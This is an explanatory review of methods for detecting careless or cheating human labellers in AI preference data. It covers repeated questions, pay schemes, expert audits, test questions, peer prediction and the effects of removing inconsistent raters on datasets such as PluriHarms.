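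Programs that complete a whole survey without a person are a separate problem, and estimates of how common they are differ widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It detected such programs in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer on every other platform. The programs it detected behaved more like older scripted bots than like language models. Differences in the quality of human respondents between types of platform had an effect several times larger than that of the programs.

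Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that Prolific funded this research and employs two of its authors. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, objects that outsiders can't verify the result because Prolific hasn't given them access to its detection tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found much higher rates. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The two projects used different tests, and somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a single hard question might fail one test and pass the other. A company can't apply a single figure from these projects to its own workforce.

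Researchers agree more about what AI systems *can* do. Westwood built an automated survey respondent and concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human, according to the abstract in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that he overstates the danger and conflates separate risks. The journal that had published Westwood rejected their reply, and two of the five have worked for or advised Prolific. But one of those two, Andrew Gordon, told Retraction Watch that three chatbots beat humans on nearly all the quality measures in his team's survey. In software engineering, *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) found that suspicious answers can pass both attention checks and checks for consistent demographic details.

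None of this research measured preference labels, where the temptation to use a chatbot may be different. Clicking at random is quicker than asking a chatbot, so a labeller who wants to save effort and expects no checks has little reason to use one. A chatbot becomes more attractive if the answers are long, if she has to explain her choice in writing, or if the company punishes random clicking. So if a company starts repeating questions, some labellers who click at random may switch to using a chatbot.

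In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, one researcher says that 5% to 10% of online data is probably junk, depending on the platform. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 labellers cheat, 50 by tossing a coin and 50 by using a chatbot or a fixed rule, and the other 900 are careful. The company's test misses 5% of the coin-tossers, wrongly flags 5% of the careful labellers, and passes all the other cheats because their answers are consistent. It will flag about 48 cheats and 45 careful people, so nearly half of those it flags are innocent, and it will pass about 52 of the 100 cheats.

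### Paying for matches

A company can also use repeats to set pay. Liu and colleagues analyse this with a principal-agent model, which economists use to study how to pay someone whose effort the employer can't see. The company announces how pay will depend on n repeats, and the labeller then chooses her commitment level, η. A higher η takes more effort, and the last few percentage points take the most. The company gains from more careful labels, though each improvement is worth less than the one before. She accepts the job only if it is at least as good for her as turning it down.

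If the company could see η, it would choose the level that suits it best and pay a fixed wage for exactly that level. Liu and colleagues use this ideal as a benchmark and calculate how far the company falls short of it under two simple schemes. In the first, the labeller receives a bonus if she reaches a set number of matches. For large n, the shortfall is of the order of

1 / √(I n log n)

In the second, her pay rises by the same amount with every match, and the shortfall is of the order of

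1 / (I n)

Here I is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one repeat reveals about η:

I = c² / (1 − c²η²), where c = 1 − δ

The η in this formula is the level the company would choose if it could see that level. Liu and colleagues also prove that no scheme can beat the order 1/(I n). Like their earlier bound, these formulas describe only how quickly the shortfall shrinks. Going from 50 repeats to 200 cuts the shortfall to about a quarter of its size under proportional pay, but only to about 43% under the bonus.

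Here too, the company needs more repeats when preferences are unstable. With η = 0.95, I falls from about 7.2 at δ = 0.02 to about 0.15 at δ = 0.64, so the company would need nearly 50 times as many repeats for the same shortfall.

Proportional pay does better because chance affects many small payments instead of one large one. As an example that is not in the paper, suppose the company pays a $100 bonus for at least 123 matches out of 131, the test that separates η = 0.80 from η = 0.95 when δ = 0.02. A labeller with η = 0.95 misses the bonus about 4% of the time, and a slight increase in her η raises her expected bonus by about $2.90 per percentage point. Proportional pay rewards the extra care at the same rate if she earns about $4.50 per match. But the standard deviation of her pay is then about $9, compared with $19 under the bonus, where a single mismatch can cost her $100.

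The bonus also gives people far from the pass mark almost no incentive to improve. A labeller with η = 0.5 has practically no chance of 123 matches, even if she works harder and reaches 0.6. Proportional pay would give her about $29 for the improvement.

More money is at stake under proportional pay, though. A coin-tosser would earn about $274 less than the labeller with η = 0.95, while under the bonus she would lose only about $96. The base wage must be high enough to cover these deductions, and Liu and colleagues assume that the company can vary pay over a wide enough range.

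Variation in pay costs the company money only because labellers dislike risk. Someone who needs the money for rent would take a certain $96 over a 96% chance of $100, so the company has to offer her a higher average wage to make up for the risk. This premium is roughly proportional to the square of the standard deviation of her pay, so halving the standard deviation cuts the premium to about a quarter. If the labeller cared only about her average pay, proportional pay would reach the ideal with even one repeat, and the company would set a higher price per match when δ was large.

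A bonus looks much better if the labeller can choose only among a few levels of care. Frick, Iijima and Ishii showed in 2023 that the shortfall then shrinks exponentially as n grows, and that no other scheme improves on that rate. With enough repeats, a test can almost always distinguish η = 0.80 from η = 0.95. But a real labeller can slip from 0.95 to 0.94, which is much harder to detect. Liu and colleagues show that the exponential rate disappears when the labeller can choose any level of care.

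### Full pay without reading

In the model, a labeller decides only how often to be careful. When she isn't careful, she picks between the two answers at random. Liu and colleagues say that they don't assume bad intentions, and they attribute poor labels to causes such as exhaustion and lack of expertise. One objection, which is not in their paper, is that a labeller could also pick the longer answer every time.

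She then matches on all 131 repeats, so she gets the $100 bonus every week. With proportional pay, she earns about $20 more than the labeller with η = 0.95. An honest labeller with δ = 0.64 who reads every word matches on at most 68% of repeats, or about 89. The honest labeller has almost no chance of the bonus, and with proportional pay she earns about $188 less than the cheat.

The labeller can also mix reading with the rule. If she reads a share η of the comparisons and picks the longer answer on the rest, she matches on all the ones she didn't read, and

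P(match) = η × (1 − δ/2) + (1 − η) = 1 − ηδ/2

The more carefully she reads, the less often she now matches, whereas care raised her match rate when the alternative was a coin flip. With δ = 0.64, she matches 68% of the time if she reads everything, 84% if she reads half and 100% if she reads nothing. Even with δ = 0.02, reading everything lowers her match rate from 100% to 99%. So however high the company sets the price of a match, it never gives her a reason to read.

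The loss is large in the paper's numerical example. Its formulas imply that the company would ideally ask for η of about 0.94 and make a profit of about 0.30 in the model's units. The wage would be about 0.17, just enough to compensate the labeller for her effort. If she follows the rule, she makes no effort and still keeps roughly that amount or more, while the company has paid for labels that are worthless in the model.

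Even a labeller who reads everything can pass the check with misleading labels. Suppose she knows that mismatches cost her money and that most of hers come from close calls, so she picks the longer answer whenever she is unsure. Her self-agreement rate goes up and she looks more reliable to the company, but her labels on close calls now show a preference for length that she doesn't have.

Liu and colleagues remark in an appendix that careless work is easier to detect when it follows a fixed pattern. They are discussing expert audits, in which somebody else judges the same comparisons. If the company only compares a labeller's answers with her own earlier ones, a fixed pattern helps her avoid detection.

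A company can base pay on what the labeller chose as well as on whether she answers repeated questions consistently. Software can count how often she picks the longer answer across all her work, at no extra labelling cost. The company can also add test questions in which the better answer is the longer one only half the time. Always picking the longer answer then gets half of them right, the same as flipping a coin. The labeller earns her bonus only if she passes both the repeats and the checks on her choices.

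The labeller could switch to a subtler rule, such as preferring bullet points or a confident tone. The company can then balance its test questions for those features too. After that, a rule would have to depend on what the answers say to get most of the test questions right, and following it would take about as much effort as reading the answers.

This reply is convincing for labellers who follow a fixed rule, but less so for those who copy a chatbot. A chatbot repeats most of its choices and usually picks a good answer over a plainly bad one, so a labeller who copies it may pass both checks and collect full pay. The company can probably best detect her on close calls, because careful people often disagree with any given model there. If her choices match one popular model's on nearly all of them, the company has some reason to suspect that she is copying it.

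## When does re-asking beat other quality checks?

Checking a labeller's answers against those of an expert or her colleagues, or against an answer key, can expose some of the cheats who pass a consistency check, but it can also penalise a careful labeller for having unusual preferences.

### Expert audits

Liu and colleagues use two probabilities to describe how often a labeller and an expert should agree in an audit. A careful labeller prefers the first answer with probability p, which is the share of the whole population that prefers it. The expert prefers it with probability p_e. For each comparison, let

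c = 4(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2)

This is 1 when both are certain to choose the same answer, and 0 when either of them is equally likely to choose each answer. It is negative when they lean in opposite directions. If c̄ is the average of c over all the comparisons, a labeller with commitment level η agrees with the expert with probability

P(agreement) = (1 + c̄η)/2

If p is 0.8 and p_e is 0.9 on every comparison, then c̄ is 0.48. A fully careful labeller therefore agrees with the expert 74% of the time, while one who tosses a coin agrees 50% of the time.

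This is the self-agreement formula with c̄ in place of 1 − δ, so the earlier results about precision apply to audits too. If c̄ is 0.36, for example, the company needs about 3,300 inspected labels to tell η = 0.80 from η = 0.95, just as it needed about 3,300 repeats when δ was 0.64. Audits are also ambiguous in a similar way, because a low agreement rate may mean either that the labeller is careless or that she and the expert have different preferences.

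Liu and colleagues also work out how well the best conceivable audit could do. They imagine an auditor who knows p for every comparison, and add up her two error rates, for passing a careless labeller and for failing a careful one. Whatever rule she uses, the sum is at least

(1/2) × e^(−nD)

Here n is the number of inspected labels and D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how different the two labellers' choices look. D is small when most comparisons are close. Suppose the auditor wants to tell a fully careful labeller from one with η = 0.8. If p were 0.9 on every comparison, the bound would fall to 10% after about 55 labels. If p were 0.6, it would take about 1,900. (Both figures are new calculations from the formula.)

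Liu and colleagues applied the bound to four public datasets by estimating p for each. On PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, an audit needs 100 to 500 inspected labels before the combined error is reasonably low. On Skywork, a curated dataset where most preferences are clear, it needs far fewer. If each labeller produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly audit could mean inspecting a few hundred labels per person. Liu and colleagues call this infeasible, because a company that could afford it could have the experts do the labelling instead, and would then need somebody to check the experts. But a company doesn't have to reach a verdict every week, and can combine the results of smaller audits over a month or two.

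The estimates could err in either direction. No real auditor knows p, so an audit needs more labels than the bound suggests. The values of p also came from reward models or quality scores rather than from counts of how many people preferred each answer. UltraFeedback's scores came from GPT-4. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers took probabilities from a reward model and adjusted them to match the recorded labels on average. A reward model that can't tell two answers apart will put p near 0.5 even when nearly everybody prefers the same one, which makes audits look less useful than they are. The error may go the other way for Skywork, because the reward model came from the same project as the dataset and may separate the answers in its pairs unusually easily.

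### Do people differ, or does each person waver?

An audit and a set of repeats both produce a count of matches, and each match is more informative when the number that multiplies η is larger. With the same number of labels, re-asking is therefore better when

1 − δ > c̄

Liu and colleagues expect this to be the usual case. In their simulations, re-asking often makes fewer errors than the best possible audit, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF. But they chose the values of δ themselves, so the result applies only if careful labellers are stable.

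Whether the condition holds depends on why p is close to one half. If half the population always picks A and the other half always picks B, c is 0, so an audit can't tell a careful labeller from a coin-tosser. But δ is also 0, so re-asking works perfectly.

Now suppose instead that everybody wavers. Each careful labeller picks A with probability p every time she sees the comparison, and so does the expert. The following derivation is not in Liu and colleagues' paper. As the earlier section on close calls showed, a labeller like this has δ = 4p(1 − p), so

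1 − δ = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

Since the expert has the same p, the audit's coefficient is

c = 4(p − 1/2)² = (2p − 1)²

On every comparison, the labeller's second answer is exactly as useful as the expert's first. The two are therefore also equal on average, and re-asking no longer has an advantage.

Most groups are probably somewhere in between. If each person has her own probability q of picking A, and q averages p across people, then 1 − δ is the average of (2q − 1)², which exceeds (2p − 1)² by four times the variance of q. So re-asking never does worse than an audit by an expert with typical preferences, and its advantage grows as people differ more from one another.

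An expert audit can need fewer labels than re-asking if the expert is more consistent than the labellers. Suppose one answer in each pair contains a subtle error that the expert always notices, and that careful labellers notice often enough to pick the other answer 80% of the time. A careful labeller then agrees with the expert 80% of the time but with herself only 68% of the time, so c is 0.6 and 1 − δ is 0.36. To tell η = 0.80 from η = 0.95, the company needs about 960 inspected labels or about 3,300 repeats. The audit may still cost more, because an expert's hour is more expensive than a labeller's.

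A company can find out which case applies by comparing how often the trusted people whose repeats measure δ match their own earlier choices with how often they match one another. If they match themselves 80% of the time and one another 60% of the time, 1 − δ is 0.6 and c̄ is only 0.2, so re-asking is much better. If both rates are 70%, re-asking has no advantage. The trusted people need to label carefully, because carelessness lowers agreement between two people more than it lowers one person's agreement with herself, which would make re-asking look too good.

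The kidney experiments support re-asking, because on the comparison that split people most evenly, they matched their own earlier choices far more often than they would have matched one another's. But they were choosing between patients, not chatbot answers.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) provide the nearest evidence on chatbot answers in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They recruited 33 labellers from a graduate computer science course and took 720 comparisons from a dataset published by Anthropic. Two labellers judged each comparison in two tasks, done at different times. In one task, they chose the better answer or said that neither was better. In the other, they scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred each labeller's preference from the scores.

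| Who is compared | Same preference | Opposite preferences | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labellers, both choosing between answers | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| Two labellers, both scoring answers separately | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| One labeller, choosing and then scoring | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

In the remaining cases, only one of the two judgements favoured an answer. The last row isn't a true repeat, because the task also changed. A labeller might give two answers a 4 each and still prefer one of them when she has to choose. Taken at face value, the kappas of 0.50 and 0.40 mean that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with somebody else. Re-asking would then have a modest advantage, needing roughly a third fewer labels than a comparison with a colleague. Exact repeats would probably produce more self-agreement, but this study doesn't show how much more.

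### Test questions

An expert audit is inefficient when most of the comparisons it covers are close calls. A company can avoid close calls by using test questions whose answers nearly everybody agrees on. For these questions, p and p_e are both close to 1, so c is also close to 1, and each question is about as informative as a repeat for a perfectly stable labeller. Eight test questions are enough to catch most labellers who answer at random.

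Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two requirements for a good test question. Its answer should be nearly certain. If people split evenly over it, the company can't tell a thoughtful choice from a random one, so it has no fair basis for paying one labeller more than another. The question should also look like the ordinary work, because labellers who recognise it can save their effort for the questions that affect their pay.

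They suggest using a reward model to find candidates. The model estimates p for every comparison in the dataset, and the company keeps those with estimates furthest from one half. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded preference in more than 90% of such comparisons.

That is not accurate enough to use without review, although some of the mismatches may be mistakes in the recorded labels, not in the model's choices. If 10% of the answers in the key were wrong, a labeller with η = 0.95 would fail a test of eight questions with a pass mark of seven about 25% of the time, compared with less than 2% if the key were correct (a new calculation). Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend that human experts review the candidates. They also recommend keeping between a few tens and a hundred questions, because labellers who talk to each other can learn to recognise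 a small set.

They tested the second requirement on 90 people from Prolific, who each judged which of two answers was safer in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were test questions. Participants earned £1, plus a £0.50 bonus if they got both test questions right. For half of the participants, the test questions looked like the others. The other half saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which answer to select. The researchers then measured how well people did on the remaining seven comparisons, which also had fairly clear answers.

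| Type of test question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like ordinary work | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Tells people what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The researchers conclude that realistic test questions are better at identifying good labellers. But the difference between the two gaps is only 4.1 points, and its standard error is at least about 5 points, given 45 people in each group and seven comparisons per person. So the experiment supports using test questions in general more than it supports one type over the other. It also shows that two questions are a crude test. Someone answering at random would pass both a quarter of the time, while the people who failed got 81% to 83% of the other comparisons right, so most of them were reading.

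Unlike repeats, test questions can catch a labeller who misreads "helpful" as emotionally supportive. If one answer to the landlord question is warm but gives the wrong notice period, and the other is dry and correct, she will probably choose the warm one and fail.

Questions with known answers are weaker at catching labellers who use chatbots, especially if a reward model picked the questions, because another AI model is likely to get the same ones right. They also don't cover hard comparisons, while randomly chosen repeats do.

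### Agreement between labellers

A company that has no expert and no answer key can compare labellers with one another. If several people already label each comparison, this costs nothing extra. If each comparison normally gets one label, a second doubles the cost, but the company can use the extra label for training.

Carelessness and unusual preferences can lower a labeller's agreement with the majority by the same amount. Suppose 20% of labellers firmly prefer warm answers and the rest firmly prefer brief ones. The two groups choose differently on 30% of comparisons and agree on the rest. A careful labeller from the minority matches the majority 70% of the time. So does a labeller from the majority who reads 40% of the comparisons and tosses a coin on the other 60%. On repeats, the minority labeller would give the same answer nearly every time, while the coin-tosser would do so only 70%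 of the time.

A labeller's agreement rate with a colleague also depends on how careful the colleague is. If their commitment levels are η₁ and η₂, they agree with probability (1 + η₁η₂c̄)/2. When the colleague tosses a coin on a fifth of the comparisons, the labeller's agreement rate falls towards 50% even though the quality of her own work has not changed.

Dsouza and Kovatchev kept their instructions general so that people could interpret quality in their own way. Some of the disagreement they found therefore comes from the instructions rather than from poor work. The two labellers gave widely different ratings on 13% of the comparisons. For example, one might call A much better while the other called B slightly better.

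Such comparisons are hard to identify in advance, so it's hard to make agreement a fairer test by leaving them out. When the same people scored each answer on its own, they disagreed strongly about a mostly different set of items. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25, where 1 would mean they were identical. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous however one asks about them, and that the format of the task matters more than the item. But each item had only two labellers, so whether they disagreed was partly luck, and the overlap would be well below 1 even if some items really were contentious in both formats.

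They also found that language models tended to agree with each other more than the human labellers did. Labellers who copy chatbots may therefore agree with one another more often than careful labellers who do their own reading. A company that rewards agreement would then pay the copiers more.

Economists have proposed a more careful way to pay for agreement, called peer prediction after a 2005 paper by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser. If a company simply paid two people for agreeing, both could earn the maximum by always clicking left. A version that Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published in 2013 therefore subtracts the agreement that would happen anyway, which it estimates by comparing the two people's choices on *different* items. Two people who always click left agree just as often on different items as on the same one, so they earn nothing. Two careful labellers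 might agree on 80% of shared comparisons and 50% of unrelated ones, and be paid for the 30-point difference. But two people who always pick the longer answer would be paid for a 50-point difference, because they agree on every shared comparison and about half of unrelated ones. Peer prediction can also pay people to hide their own preferences, which is a problem when those are what the company wants to learn. A labeller who likes warm answers but knows that most colleagues like brief ones earns more by choosing the brief ones.

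### Checking consistency without repeats

Someone with consistent views should be fairly predictable, so a company could test a labeller's consistency by trying to predict some of her choices from the others. Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025) did this in *ARTICLE* with labels of whether comments were offensive. For each labeller, they gave a small language model, Mistral-7B, ten of her labels as examples and asked it to predict the rest. They then calculated the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its "offensive" predictions that matched her labels with the share of the comments she labelled offensive that it identified. A perfect score is 1. They treated a labeller as inconsistent if the model scored below a cut-off on her labels.

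The method flagged one labeller who had marked a comment against government control of abortion as offensive, but had marked a much ruder comment with the same view as not offensive. She had not seen the same comment twice, but the two labels are hard to reconcile.

Dutta and colleagues tried the method on 20,000 comments from Toxicity Ratings and on VOICED, which has 2,338 YouTube comments and 726 labellers. With a cut-off of 0.45, they kept about 70% of the labellers in the first dataset and 55% in the second. They then combined the remaining labels within each political group (Democrats, Republicans and independents) and used Mistral-7B to predict the group's view. The model scored 0.67 to 0.70 on Toxicity Ratings and 0.56 to 0.62 on VOICED. When they instead removed labellers with CrowdTruth, which scores people by their agreement with others, the model scored 0.64 to 0.67 on Toxicity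 Ratings and 0.44 to 0.45 on VOICED.

This comparison favours their method, because they used the same model to choose the labellers and to judge the result. If you remove the people whom Mistral-7B can't predict, its predictions will naturally be more accurate for the rest. Better evidence comes from two other language models, which flagged many of the same people. On VOICED, the overlap between any two models was 0.65 to 0.68, compared with about 0.33 for two random halves of the labellers.

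On VOICED, CrowdTruth flagged 341 labellers and the Mistral-7B method flagged 362. Both flagged 104 of the same people, fewer than the roughly 170 expected if the two methods were unrelated. So people who disagreed with others were, if anything, more predictable than average. This fits Dutta and colleagues' argument that checks based on agreement remove minority views. In their example, people from two countries at war label comments about who is winning, and such a check would remove whichever side had fewer labellers.

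It is less clear whether the method catches careless labellers. The researchers reduced a five-point scale to two categories and counted three of the five points as offensive, so someone who clicks at random marks about 60% of comments as offensive. If the model also predicts "offensive" about 60% of the time, its F1 score will average 0.5 to 0.6, depending on whether the score covers both categories or only the offensive one. (This calculation isn't in the paper.) A cut-off of 0.45 would let many random clickers through. If the score covers only offensive comments, a careful person who finds very few comments offensive can also fail because the model missed one or two.

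Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may misjudge people whose language or culture it understands poorly, and that their method can't reliably distinguish justified disagreement from inconsistency. Democrats were generally the most likely to pass. They may have been more consistent, or their views may have been easier for Mistral-7B to predict. The study didn't cover preference labelling, where somebody who always picks the longer answer would presumably be very easy to predict.

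ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. These users write their own prompts and aren't paid, so OpenAI can't easily repeat questions or insert test questions. For such cases, *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. An attentive user should prefer the stronger model's answer more often than not, while someone who clicks at random will pick it about half the time.

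If attentive people prefer the stronger model with probability μ (mu), a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

This has the same ambiguity as the formula for repeats. A fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 picks the stronger model 60% of the time, and so does a user with μ = 1 who pays attention to only a fifth of the comparisons. Cai and Li resolve this by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ. A statistical procedure then uses everybody's choices to estimate how attentiveness varies across users, and from that, each user's attentiveness.

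They tested this on simulated users, not real ones. A reward model made the choices of an attentive user, and each of the 400 users labelled 50 comparisons. Cai and Li kept the labels of the 80% who seemed most attentive, trained a language model on them, and measured how often its answers beat those of the original model. Across two sets of prompts and two assumed mixes of users, this win rate was 1 to 6 percentage points higher than when they trained on everyone's labels. They also varied how different the two answering models were:

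| Models that wrote the answers | μ | All users | Top 80% by estimated attentiveness | Users chosen by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B for both | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the same model writes both answers, attentive and random users alike pick each side half the time, so the method can't tell them apart.

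A company could use this with paid labellers too, and every ordinary label would count as a test. With μ = 0.74, each label is much less informative than a repeat, and 50 labels leave a standard error of about 0.26 for a labeller with η = 0.95. After 1,000 labels the standard error is about 0.06, roughly what 40 repeats would give if δ were 0.02. (These figures, too, are new calculations.)

The method measures agreement with the assumption that the stronger model's answers are better, rather than consistency. In the simulation, all attentive users have the same reward model's preferences, so the assumption can't be wrong for any of them. A real user who preferred the weaker model's answers because they were shorter would look like someone clicking at random, however carefully she read. Someone who always picked the longer answer would look attentive if the stronger model wrote more.

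### Comparing the checks

Most companies should probably start with repeated questions and test questions. Both are cheap, and a careful labeller with unusual preferences can pass both. Test questions also catch labellers who follow a fixed rule, which repeats miss. If labellers may be copying chatbots, the company needs another check too.

| Check | Cost | Needs a correct answer? | Catches | Misses or gets wrong |
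|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats | One extra label each | No | Random clicks; favourite sides, if the answers swap positions | Fixed rules, chatbots, misread instructions; can flag careful people who waver |
| Expert audit | An expert's time for each label | No, but the expert's preferences become the standard | Random clicks, many fixed rules, misread instructions | Little use when people are evenly split; can flag people whose tastes differ from the expert's |
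| Test questions | One extra label each, plus time to choose and review them | Yes | Random clicks, fixed rules, some misread instructions | Chatbots, carelessness on hard comparisons, labellers who share answers |
| Agreement between labellers | At least two labels per comparison | No | Random clicks, one person's fixed rule or misreading | Mistakes and chatbots that many labellers share; can flag minority views |
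| Peer prediction | At least two labels per comparison, plus bonuses | No | Discourages random clicks and favourite sides | Shared rules and chatbots; rewards guessing what others prefer |
| Predicting labels with a language model | Computing time and enough labels per person | No | Some erratic labelling | Fixed rules; can flag people whom the model understands poorly |
| Answers from a stronger and a weaker model | A second model and an estimate of μ | No, but one model must be better | Random clicks and favourite sides | Chatbots and rules that favour the stronger model; can flag people who prefer the weaker one |

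## What happens when inconsistent labellers are removed?

A company that finds labellers who contradict themselves can delete their labels and stop sending them work. The remaining labels will be more consistent, but the mix of opinions they reflect may also change, because labellers who contradict themselves may hold different views from those who don't.

### Removing half the raters

Ghafouri and colleagues examined how removing inconsistent labellers affects the PluriHarms dataset, in which 100 people each rated the harm of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026, *PluriHarms*).

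Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues couldn't calculate self-agreement rates. Instead, they sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy. For each labeller and each theme with at least five prompts, they divided the variance of her ratings within the theme by the variance of equally sized random sets of her ratings. A ratio of 0 means she rated everything in the theme alike, and a ratio of 1 means her ratings varied as much within the theme as in a random set.

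They then split people at the median ratio. The more consistent half rated content 13.19 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and their mean harm rating was −0.65.

To see how selecting labellers by consistency could affect small panels, they repeatedly drew five people for each prompt and recorded the majority verdict, with 50 as the cut-off for harmful. Panels drawn only from the consistent half reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everybody on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the inconsistent half did so on 11.

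According to the paper's headline figure, filtering out inconsistent people flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. That figure appears to be the sum of the two results, 17 of 150 (11.3%) and 11 of 150 (7.3%). If so, removing the inconsistent half would flip only 11.3%. The 13.19 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

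Some verdicts would flip even if the company removed people at random. Suppose 52 of 100 people consider a prompt harmful. If the company keeps a random 50 of the 100, the majority reverses about 27% of the time. Li and colleagues deliberately filled PluriHarms with borderline prompts, so it may contain many votes this close. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts would flip if they removed half the people at random, and their robustness checks cover how common inconsistency is, not the effect of filtering.

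But even if inconsistency explained all 17 flips, they would show only that removing inconsistent labellers changes the data. Nobody can tell whether the new verdicts are better than the old ones, because there is no correct harm rating to compare them with.

### Error or a different opinion?

The inconsistent labellers may have been adding error. Someone who moves the slider at random gives ratings that average about 50, which pulls the averages for very harmful and harmless prompts toward the middle. If the inconsistent labellers were rating this way, removing them brings the averages closer to what people think.

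Random ratings alone can't explain a gap of 13 points, though. All 100 people rated the two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, and each question averaged 6.2. Even if every careful person had answered 0, at most 12% of these ratings could have been random. If all the random ratings came from the inconsistent half, that half was rating at random about 25% of the time. At that rate, a 13-point gap would require careful people to give an average rating of 103, which is above the scale's maximum of 100. This calculation is new. People may guess more often on difficult prompts than on obviously harmless ones, so guessing could still explain part of the gap.

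The inconsistent people may also have held different views, which is quite likely given how Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency. Suppose five prompts about locks range from how a lock works to how to pick one without leaving a trace, and five other prompts are harmless. One person rates every lock prompt 90. Another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Both rate the harmless prompts 10. The first person has an inconsistency ratio of 0 and an average rating of 50. The second has a ratio of about 1.1, slightly worse than random, and an average of 30. Yet the second person's ratings follow the severity of the requests exactly, and might be the same a week later. PluriHarms contains prompts at many levels of harm by design, so the correlation of −0.65 may come partly from people like the second rater.

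Filtering by self-agreement rate avoids this problem but can remove people whose preferences are mild. Suppose that all labellers read carefully, and that on every comparison 30% of them firmly prefer the longer answer, while the other 70% mildly prefer the shorter one and pick it four times out of five. The shorter answer gets 56% of the labels. But the people with the mild preference repeat their own choice when re-asked only 68% of the time, so a threshold of 85% removes nearly all of them, and the longer answer gets almost all of the remaining labels.

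*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that training a Bradley-Terry reward model on labels from people who disagree is closely connected to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. Removing a labeller is therefore a bit like removing a voter.

A company might not notice such a shift by checking the backgrounds of the raters who are left. Ghafouri and colleagues tested 14 personal traits as predictors of inconsistency in 97 of the raters, and none was significant at the usual 5% level. So the remaining half could have much the same mix of backgrounds as the whole group and still rate content as more harmful.

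The best way to separate error from opinion would be to have each person rate the same prompts several times. Averaging those ratings cancels out random errors, so any gap that remains between the consistent and inconsistent halves is a difference of opinion. The existing data allow a weaker test on the harmless prompts. Random error would make the inconsistent half rate these higher than the other half does, while a more permissive attitude would not.

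### The debate in health economics

Health economists have argued for at least twenty years about deleting answers that seem irrational. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between options, such as treatments, that differ in several features. Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting ‘irrational’ responses from discrete choice experiments*, describe two kinds of answers that researchers had deleted. Some failed a test of non-satiation, the assumption that people prefer more of a good thing to less. Others suggested lexicographic preferences, where a person chooses based on one feature and ignores the rest.

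Lancsar and Louviere object that deletion may remove valid preferences, bias the sample and make the estimates less precise. They add that random utility theory may be able to cope with inconsistent answers, which makes sense because random utility models already allow for some odd choices. They recommend caution about deletion rather than a ban, and they don't claim that every answer is rational.

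In *Rationalising the 'irrational'* (2009), Ryan, Watson and Entwistle investigated inconsistent answers by asking people to think aloud as they chose. A blog post by Healthcare Economist, *think aloud a tool for experimental economists* (2009), quotes an unemployed participant who at first rejected an option because it cost £48, but after more questions found that "the cost was coming out of the equation". This person's choices alone look inconsistent, but the explanation shows that they were paying attention. A researcher who wants to know what people would really pay might still have good reason to distrust the later answers.

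The case for deletion is weaker in preference labelling. Picking an option that is worse in every respect is probably a mistake, but reversing a close call between two emails may not be.

### Counting some labels less

A company can keep an inconsistent labeller's labels but give them less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each labeller's contribution to the reward model's training by a reliability score.

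The benefit depends on how careless she is. Suppose a company wants to know which of two answers most people prefer, and the vote is close. It has N labels from people with commitment levels η₁ to η_N. If it counts all the labels equally, they are worth as much as

(η₁ + … + η_N)² / N

labels from fully careful people. If it weights each label by the labeller's η, they are worth

η₁² + … + η_N²

These formulas are a new calculation. They assume that careless labellers choose at random when they don't read, and have the same preferences as everyone else when they do. The table applies the formulas to 100 labels from fully careful people and 100 from a less careful group.

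| η of the less careful group | Delete their labels | Count all labels equally | Weight labels by η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 78 | 106 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 113 | 125 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 162 | 164 |

Labellers who answer at random do a lot of damage, and deleting their labels works as well as weighting them. But labels from people who read half of the comparisons are worth keeping, even without weights. When the attentive and inattentive groups are the same size, deleting the inattentive group's labels is better than counting all labels equally only if η, the share of comparisons that group reads, is below about 0.41.

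The company has to know η to weight labellers properly. Repeated questions measure only η(1 − δ), so weights calculated from them also penalise careful people who waver, though less than removal would.

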